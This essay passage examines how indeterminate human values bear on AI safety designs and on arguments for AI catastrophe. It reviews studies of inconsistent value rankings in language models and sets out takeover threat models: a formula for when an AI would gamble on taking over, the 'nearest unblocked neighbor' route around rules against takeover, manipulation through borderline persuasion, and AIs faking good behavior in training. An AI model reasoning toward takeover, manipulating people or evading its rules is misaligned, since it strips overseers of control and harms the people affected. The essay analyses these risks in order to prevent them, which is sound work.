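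Chang accepts that her design would be slow and that it rules out full autonomy in fields full of hard cases, such as prison sentencing. She counts this partly as an advantage. Wang notes that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it returned every hard choice to its passengers. Settling distant galaxies is less urgent, so waiting would sacrifice relatively little unless a faster-moving AI is competing for the same galaxies.

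A UK public grant for AI safety supports work on Chang's design, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law. Chang writes in her draft that there are very many difficulties in building it.

### How language models handle close choices

Researchers have begun to test whether current AI systems can express something like Chang's fourth output. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) asked 24 language models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they would put first. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. A test without those two options would have recorded a preference every time.

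Discarding the neutral answers improved the match between the models' stated preferences and their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation) rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So the remaining preferences seem more stable than the ones the models express only under pressure. But answering "Depends" doesn't show that a model has recognized two options as on a par. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy does depend on the situation, and the answer may also come from a habit of avoiding controversy.

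In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a different test, which measured how models' choices change when one option gets better. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had 16 model configurations choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model values the outcomes consistently, improving a statement should never make the model choose it less often. On average, 59.5 percent of the sequences of versions passed this test. The figure ranged from 10.1 percent for a model without the usual training to follow instructions to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning.

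When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. But suppose a model prefers an unrelated statement to version 5 and prefers version 4 to the unrelated statement. It would swap version 5 for the unrelated statement, then swap that for version 4, which it ranks below version 5 in a direct comparison. This is the swap from A to N to A-minus. Not every dip in the results is large enough to reverse a choice, but Ajayi and colleagues give this kind of reversal as an example of what goes wrong.

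The models chose firmly, but their choices were inconsistent with one another. Ajayi and colleagues report that the win rates were mostly near 0 or 100 percent. If the models had seen the options as on a par and picked at random because they had no way to say "neither", the win rates would have been near 50 percent, with small accidental dips. Extra reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models, raising the largest one's pass rate from 41.3 to 58.6 percent, but it lowered the rate for another model.

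Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models say which of two moral violations was worse. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, a single ranking fit the answers under a lenient standard, and in only 8 did the models follow one decisively. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet averaging all the answers made four of the five models appear to have clear and very similar rankings. An AI developer who looked only at the averages would see a complete set of values where the individual answers don't show one. The researchers read the models' answers before any reasoning, so the instability may be smaller in models that deliberate. People's answers also change with the order of the options.

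Models that grade other models' work show a similar pattern. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models gave paired answers nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When they had to pick the better answer, they often chose differently when asked again.

None of these studies both let the model say "neither" and then slightly improved one option, as the test for parity requires. Wang argues that choices alone could never distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty, because the difference lies in how someone understands the options. Even so, the results count against treating a current model's firm answer as evidence that a determinate answer exists.

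### What each design still has to know

Several proposals for safer AI would apply to open questions even if nobody settles which decision rule is correct. They all require people to have verdicts about something other than the options themselves.

The most direct design is an AI that asks people when it is unsure. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, an approach associated with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the AI doesn't know a person's goals and learns them by observing and interacting with that person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds the option of deferring to a person, which is usually missing from models of whether an AI will let people shut it down.

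Chang has two doubts about learning by asking. At some point the machine will treat its learning as complete, and what it has learned may not be what people meant. It is also unclear how to convey every unspoken limit on a request. For example, someone who asks to go to the store does not usually mean every day. Indeterminacy adds another difficulty, because an AI that assumes every person has a complete set of goals will interpret "I don't know" as missing information. It may keep asking until the person gives an answer, which the questions may have created.

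Letting people reply that two options are incomparable would help only somewhat, since Wang doubts that most respondents can distinguish this from being unsure or indifferent. An AI that asks people also needs a verdict on what counts as asking, including whom to ask and when to stop. That verdict matters much more if the AI can influence the replies.

Another design keeps the AI close to familiar options and limits how hard it optimizes. As in the earlier example, the AI picks at random from the best 1 percent of options, which here are the actions a careful person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. No action then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for that person, so if the person would cause a disaster once in a million cases, the AI will cause one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds under every admissible completion, whatever counts as a disaster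 under it, because it restricts the probabilities of the actions and doesn't depend on their scores.

That is an unusually good property when verdicts are missing, but how much protection the limit gives depends on how bad the usual harm is. On a completion that counts ordinary farming as a catastrophe for animals, a limit of a hundred times the usual harm still allows a much larger catastrophe. The designers also need to know what counts as a familiar option. Writing a persuasive letter is familiar, but having ten million copies of an AI each write one on the same morning is not, even though each letter looks normal by itself. An AI that stays with familiar options will also probably never build B or C, so it gives up whichever of them would have been wonderful.

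Armstrong's proposal is more ambitious. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AI safety podcast interview, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it becomes able to change the words. The training data never showed whether the face or the word mattered, so the AI should notice that the two no longer always match and consider both interpretations.

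It would then combine the interpretations conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. With logarithms, going from 100 to 200 counts as much as going from 500 to 1000, and a score of 0 is infinitely bad. The AI would therefore reject B and C and build the agreed improvement. If it could divide its galaxies equally between B and C, and the scores were proportional to the number of galaxies, it would score 500 on both completions and prefer that. Armstrong's own example is the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives. He thinks the figure is undefined for most people, but most of the possible answers would leave a world with both art and people.

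Adding the logarithms of a future's scores solves one of the problems with scales. Multiplying every U2 score by 10 adds the same amount to each future's total, so the AI's choice stays the same. But adding 1000 to every U2 score still makes B the winner. The method therefore needs a verdict on which futures are worth nothing, and people may well have one, since most would put a universe of dust at about zero. It doesn't work for a future that scores below zero, such as the imperfect emulations at −500, because negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm.

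Armstrong calls the method a placeholder and says it doesn't really work for directly opposed values, such as when one interpretation welcomes extreme suffering and another wants people to flourish. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a simpler case: someone might want a high bank balance until the Bitcoin record reaches a certain length and a low one afterward. Armstrong would ignore such interpretations unless something in the person's behavior suggested them. The same rule excludes "quood", but he admits that it relies on human judgment about which changes are relevant. He also suggests that we could sometimes avoid hard cases by not creating them. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because few beings are on the border of being human, and we could decide not to create such beings.

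In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to match human preferences. They want the people the AI affects to negotiate these standards. They deny that rationality requires a complete ranking of possible futures. Under their proposal, many AI systems would fill different roles, and none would need such a ranking. They also suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only locally.

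This design avoids choosing among the five futures. An assistant whose role doesn't include redesigning humanity shouldn't build B or C, however they score. Such a norm can forbid an action without comparing outcomes, and people may agree much more easily on what an assistant must never do than on what the best galaxy would look like.

Wang replies that the norms of a role can themselves make options incomparable. A system that allocates donated livers should both treat regions fairly and save lives. Sending organs farther gives the sickest patients a more equal chance, but it keeps organs in transit longer. Researchers who simulated hundreds of allocation policies could discard those that another policy beat on every measure, but left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

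Negotiating in more detail would settle some of these trade-offs, but this would be harder for roles that nobody has performed, since the parties would have no practice to draw on. Even a simple prohibition can leave new cases unsettled. An assistant's norms forbid it to kill the five friends, but they may not determine whether helping them merge at their own request would count as killing them.

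## Which arguments for AI catastrophe are affected

If an assistant misjudges whether helping five friends merge counts as killing them, the mistake concerns at most five people. Arguments for AI catastrophe concern far larger losses, and many of them don't rely on cases this unclear. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc discusses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise is about what the far future ought to contain. Value fragility is relevant to this argument only as a reason to believe the second premise or to think that what follows the destruction will be worthless.

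Carlsmith distinguishes three things that value fragility might help explain: why the future would be poor after a superintelligence took over, why an AI would want to take over if it could do so easily, and why it would want to even if the attempt was difficult and might fail.

### The future after a takeover

Yudkowsky's original post is about how good the future will be, and that argument does depend on value being fragile. If value were not fragile, an AI with nearly right values might take over and still build a future people would be glad of.

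How much indeterminacy matters depends on how far the AI's goals are from ours. If they are far, it matters very little. Every completion that respects ordinary verdicts ranks a universe of paperclips below one where people live well, however many questions those verdicts leave open. If the AI's goals are close to ours, it may build something like future B, which contradicts no shared verdict, although people who feel strongly about the matter may still lose a great deal.

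Carlsmith worries that the constant use of paperclips as an example makes fragility look more plausible than it is, because fragility is a claim about slight differences from human values, and paperclips are a large one. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of these concepts. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its choices differed radically from those of an AI with the normal concepts. Humans are also most likely to have no settled verdict in cases like this.

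### Extinction and loss of control

Under most value systems, it would be terrible for an AI to kill everyone. Someone who cares about happiness would object to the loss of all future human happiness, someone who cares about rights to more than eight billion violations, and almost everyone to the deaths of the people they love. But Carlsmith points out that people who mainly want to prevent suffering are comparatively untroubled by a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of these suffer. A strict negative utilitarian might even prefer painless extinction to a human future that contains some misery. Others may think that joyful artificial minds would be worthy successors to humanity, though they would still object to paperclips.

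If we are completing one person's values, these dissenters make no difference, and most people can regard extinction as determinately bad. If we are completing humanity's values and accept every ranking that some thoughtful person holds, extinction is no longer determinately bad. But that standard would also make most other verdicts indeterminate, including the condemnation of a cruel dictator whom a few thoughtful people approved of.

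Permanent disempowerment is more contested. Suppose an AI keeps everyone healthy, safe and entertained, but makes every important decision itself and will never give up its power. People who value self-government will object whatever the AI does, but someone who cares only about happiness may welcome it if the results are good. Carlsmith acknowledges that a perfectly benevolent AI dictator might seem ideal by definition, but he has a strong intuition against installing one.

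The five futures show how the verdict on disempowerment could be missing. Suppose people in control of their own affairs would reach the agreed improvement, which scores 200 on both completions, while an AI in control would build B, which scores 1000 on U1 and 0 on U2. If the completions count only what the future contains, losing control is a gain of 800 on U1 and a loss of 200 on U2. If people also judge that being ruled is bad, B loses points on both completions. But B would have to lose more than 800 points on U1 for disempowerment to be determinately worse, and people may not have a verdict on how much self-government is worth.

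An AI might leave people alive and free in most ways but permanently settle three disputed questions. It might decide that software copies of people are people and give them votes. It might fill distant planets with an enormous population whose lives are mildly pleasant, when it could have created a smaller one whose lives were superb. And it might let parents enhance their children's intelligence without limit. Calling this outcome a catastrophe because the AI's values were slightly wrong assumes that these questions have right answers, but fearing extinction does not.

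The critic could object instead that the answers are permanent. Carlsmith mentions early decisions about space colonization and global governance as cases where an AI's wrong answers could become locked in. A guest interviewed by Wiblin on a podcast likewise argues that locking in today's best guesses forever risks keeping errors that nobody can yet see. Both arguments assume that an answer can be wrong, so they apply to questions whose answers are underdetermined. If the questions are indeterminate, the critic can say at most that people lost the chance to work out their own answers. That is a weaker complaint than one about extinction, though many people would still care about it.

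### Taking over when it is easy

Suppose an AI values the future that humans would create at 99 out of 100, and the future it would create itself at 100. If it is almost certain to succeed in taking over and has many ways to do so, it can probably find one that doesn't violate any rule it cares about. It then has a reason to take over to gain the last point. It would do so even if its values were very close to ours and we lost almost nothing by its standards.

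Carlsmith thinks the argument for expecting an easy takeover doesn't require value fragility, because it applies with roughly the same force to an AI whose long-term values are exactly right. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a *sovereign*. It wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so they could safely let it run the galaxies even if it didn't accept human correction. A sovereign would still take over the world, but people would like what it did next.

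Indeterminacy in our views about the far future does not affect the argument that an AI wants more control because control helps it achieve its goals. The AI has that incentive whether or not any fact about humans makes its plans wrong.

Indeterminacy in the AI's rules may matter, though. Designers could try to give the AI an aversion to takeovers as such, perhaps because they are unfair or illegitimate. But an AI with a strong goal will tend to look for the *nearest unblocked neighbor*, a plan that achieves much the same thing as the forbidden one without being prohibited. If the AI is forbidden to lie, for example, it may try to gain power by saying only true things. Suppose no fact settles whether persuading every voter with carefully selected truths counts as a takeover. An AI that sincerely rejects takeovers could then do this without breaking its own rule, and the vaguer the rule, the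 more such plans it will allow.

### Taking over when it might fail

If an AI might lose, it has to compare the gamble with the best future it can get without one. Carlsmith lists five things that bear on its choice, and a simple way to combine them is to say that the AI will attempt a takeover only if

*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *H*.

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *T* is how much it values having taken over, *F* is how much it values the result of a failed attempt, *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and *H* is how much it values the best future in which humans stay in control.

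Let *T* be 100, *F* be 0 and *I* be 5. An AI that values the human-run future at 90 needs a better than 95 percent chance of success, while one that values it at 5 needs a chance just above 10 percent.

Fragility gives a reason to expect *H* to be low. If humans keep control and optimize the universe intensely for human values, an AI with slightly different values should expect the result to be nearly worthless by its own standards. This argument depends on how an AI would judge a human future, whereas Yudkowsky's post was about how humans would judge an AI's. It can make humans and AIs look like opponents who each stand to lose everything.

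If human values are incomplete, the AI may have less to fear. People with no settled view of how to use distant galaxies may not optimize them intensely for anything, and could offer some to an AI without a determinate loss. If a few galaxies would satisfy the AI almost completely, such an offer might raise *H* from 5 to 90. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be much harder to satisfy this way. The AI would also have to trust the offer, and people without settled views may change their minds. The guest on Wiblin's podcast recommends training AIs to be very risk averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. These measures would help whether or not human values are determinate, but people may find them easier to accept if they have no other plans for what the AI would receive.

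Carlsmith mentions other reasons an AI might prefer not to gamble on a takeover. An AI that needs help from many others may have to share what it gains with them. If ten AIs with different values split the universe equally, *T* might fall to 10 for each, and with *I* and *H* both at 5, even certain success would be no better than leaving humans in control. An AI may also have short-term goals, such as finishing its assigned task, that a takeover would disrupt.

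### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reconstructs the core argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, roughly as follows.

1. Methods like today's will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behavior in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that is basically valueless to humans.
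3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and optimize hard for what it wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and make the world basically valueless to humans.

The second premise looks like value fragility, but Yudkowsky has said that he doesn't press his old thesis very hard in the book, because he thinks current technology is too poor to produce a near miss, such as an AI that lacks only boredom or consciousness. He now expects an AI that gets some parts of its goal roughly right on the training cases, while the option that maximizes that goal is quite different from what its designers hoped for. The book compares this with human evolution, in which natural selection favored reproduction but produced creatures who use condoms and like ice cream.

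If Yudkowsky is right about this, indeterminacy barely affects the book's argument, because an AI that misses by that much will land outside every admissible completion. People who are more hopeful about training, such as Carlsmith, have more reason to think about indeterminacy. He notes that natural selection couldn't give humans the goal of reproductive fitness, because early humans had no such concept, whereas AI systems learn human concepts such as honesty from a vast amount of text before developers shape their behavior. The more this helps, the more an AI's errors will resemble near misses, and the more often human verdicts won't settle whether they are errors at all.

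Carlsmith also questions the book's reason for expecting AIs to be ambitious. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. This implies that *T* is greater than *H* in the formula above, but not that the difference is big enough to outweigh the risk of failure and the AI's aversion to what a takeover would involve, unless both are close to zero.

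### Safe on the inputs an AI meets

Carlsmith's main reply doesn't depend on those doubts. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization for long-term goals that aren't exactly right creates a roughly worthless world, but he denies that people need to build AIs with such goals. He thinks they should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, for example by escaping human control or resisting shutdown. AI researchers often call a system that accepts correction in this way *corrigible*.

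An AI like this can have somewhat strange motives and still be safe. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI will be as safe as the first if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, you can reasonably trust both Bob and Sally with your money even if they disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act is honest.

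The reply also relies on a difference between sorting options and maximizing. An image classifier can recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs even if a search for the image it rates most catlike would turn up something that isn't a cat. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to go rogue is more like recognizing cats. An honest person usually rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Even an AI that did try to be as honest or as "schmonest" as possible would not obviously need to control the world, whereas an AI with almost any long-term goal would find control useful.

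Indeterminacy does little to weaken this plan. The AI will meet borderline cases of honesty, but where no fact settles whether an action is honest, the AI makes no mistake by treating it as honest or as dishonest. The actions that worry Carlsmith most, such as killing everyone or lying about one's motives, are not borderline. An AI that follows instructions can also leave questions about merged minds and distant galaxies to people, so it has less need to fill the gaps in their values.

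Whether developers can build such an AI is a separate question. They would have to train it in situations where going rogue couldn't succeed, make sure that it wasn't faking good behavior there, and then rely on its behavior carrying over to situations where it could succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks that developers might keep the difference small by increasing an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, and then testing it thoroughly at its new level before using it. One commenter on the essay objects that this approach should examine the AI's goals rather than its behavior. On this view, an AI that cares only about reward will behave well as long as it can't escape control, and we should expect it to stop once it can.

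That objection would be just as strong if human values were fully determinate. Carlsmith's optimism also rests partly on how well the AI systems of 2025 followed instructions in new situations, and he warns that this evidence could change fast. He was about to join Anthropic, an AI developer, when he wrote the essay. He asks for an argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a slight change in an AI's decision rules that made no difference in training would probably lead to a catastrophic attempt to gain power. He doesn't think anyone has given one, but he still calls relying on AIs with strange motives extremely scary.

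### Manipulation as an exception

Under the plan, an AI has to get only the clear cases right, provided that its mistakes about the unclear ones are small or people can correct them. Carlsmith thinks this fails for manipulation. Direct brainwashing is a clear case, but emotional rhetoric often isn't, and he finds it plausible that systematic manipulation of humanity by AIs would be an existential catastrophe.

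Carlsmith suggests postponing most of the subtle questions. Developers would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them for research that doesn't require very humanlike judgment, and then use that research to build AIs that could help with issues like settling space. But the question of manipulation can't be postponed, because the early research would rely on AIs that are probably at least as persuasive as those in the experiments described earlier.

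In unclear cases, an AI also has to match human thinking more closely. It needs a concept of manipulation close to ours and a similar way of extending it, because small differences in either could change the answer. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence wondering whether it may interact with someone through a million bots and a highly complex data structure. It may be unable to explain the plan to a human well enough to ask.

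Indeterminacy makes this argument stronger. Suppose there is no fact about whether the million bots are manipulative. An AI that goes ahead doesn't contradict any human verdict, but the people it influences may lose the ability to notice that anything happened, and may then approve of whatever it does next. Telling the AI to avoid all borderline cases would help only if it could still have enough useful conversations. A superintelligence that could foresee the effect of every sentence on its listener might find that nearly all of them were borderline. People could limit this danger by having AIs with different aims check one another's conversations, although the checkers would also need a concept of manipulation.

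### When humans run the future

If value is fragile, small differences between humans' values could also be ruinous, such as those between classical and negative utilitarians, or even between one person's values at different times. Selfishness adds further differences, because two people who each want a galaxy of luxury for themselves have the same kind of goal, but each would be disappointed if the other succeeded. On this argument, a future run by some humans could look nearly worthless to most others.

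Carlsmith thinks that people who find this prediction absurd should ask what makes AIs different. One answer is that AIs differ from us psychologically much more than we differ from one another. People who find the prediction believable should worry about powerful humans as well as AIs. Carlsmith would not be surprised if other people's ideal futures were pretty great by his standards. He also thinks that a little kindness could prevent much of the loss. If Alice wants galaxies full of cathedrals but also cares somewhat about what Bob wants, and Bob wants only one green planet, Alice can satisfy him while giving up very little. Her kindness would help Bob less if he wanted every galaxy.

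Indeterminacy weakens the argument for some people but not for others. Ana has no view about merging until a procedure gives her one, so she has no determinate complaint about a future full of merged minds or one without them. The campaigner against animal suffering has settled convictions, and she could lose a great deal if someone who doesn't share them takes control. An AI that shared her concern for animals might build a better future by her standards than a human who didn't, even if she would still object to an AI taking power.

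### When the AI's values are incomplete

An AI's values might also fail to settle some choices. Carlsmith remarks that if a value system contradicts itself, it may be unclear what it would mean to optimize for it very hard, or at all. That is a problem for every argument that depends on a superintelligence pursuing one definite goal. The language models whose choices failed to form a consistent ranking suggest that an AI could have such values.

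But an AI without a definite goal can still have a definite reason to seek power. Suppose its values leave open whether it should make paperclips or staples. Controlling the world's steel would help it make either one, so it has a determinate preference for taking the steel. People lose the steel whichever product the AI later chooses.

If completions of the AI's values disagree about power, the outcome depends on how the AI handles the disagreement. Suppose a takeover scores 100 and a human-run future 30 on one completion, while they score 60 and 80 on another. An AI that acts only when all its completions agree will leave humans in control, but one that accepts any option that is best on some completion may take over. An AI could also reflect until it resolved the conflict, and its developers might be unable to predict the result.

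Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to become consistent, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources through a series of trades. Carlsmith doubts that this pressure is strong, because in humans, energy and charisma seem to contribute much more to success than immunity to such trades. He adds that an agent can be consistent at each moment without pursuing one goal over time. For example, someone who refuses to lie today, knowing this will lead her to tell five lies later, isn't trying to minimize her lies. An AI like this might never have a single final goal to impose on the universe, but it could still do serious damage in pursuit of the goals it had at the time.

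### How indeterminacy affects each argument

The table gives the effect of indeterminacy in human values, except in the last row, where the AI's own values are incomplete.

| Argument | Step that uses fragility | Effect of indeterminacy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with nearly right values takes over and wastes the future | Small errors in its values lose most of the value | Weaker | Some apparent errors contradict no verdict, though people with firm convictions can still lose |
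| An AI with very strange values takes over and wastes the future (Yudkowsky and Soares) | What the AI most wants is worthless to humans, but the gap is large | None, or almost none | The result is bad on every plausible completion |
| An AI kills everyone | None | None | Nearly everyone has a verdict against it, apart from a few dissenting value systems |
| An AI permanently takes control but treats people well | None, if losing control is bad in itself | Weaker | People may have no verdict on how much self-government is worth |
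| An AI takes over because it is easy | None | None, or slightly stronger | Control is useful for almost any goal, and vague rules against takeover leave more ways around them |
| An AI risks a difficult takeover | The AI finds a human-run future nearly worthless | Weaker | People can offer it resources for which they have no settled plans |
| An instruction-following AI goes rogue in a new situation | None, unless slight changes to its decision rules are catastrophic | None, or almost none | The most dangerous actions are clear cases |
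| An AI manipulates people | A slightly different concept of manipulation gives disastrous answers | Stronger | Borderline cases are common, and a choice that breaks no rule can still remove people's ability to correct it |
| Some humans build a future that others find poor | Small differences between people matter under extreme optimization | Weaker for undecided people, none for people with firm convictions | Only people with a verdict have a determinate complaint |
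| An AI with incomplete values seizes power | It optimizes hard for one definite goal | Weaker | It may have no such goal, though power can be useful on every completion of its values |
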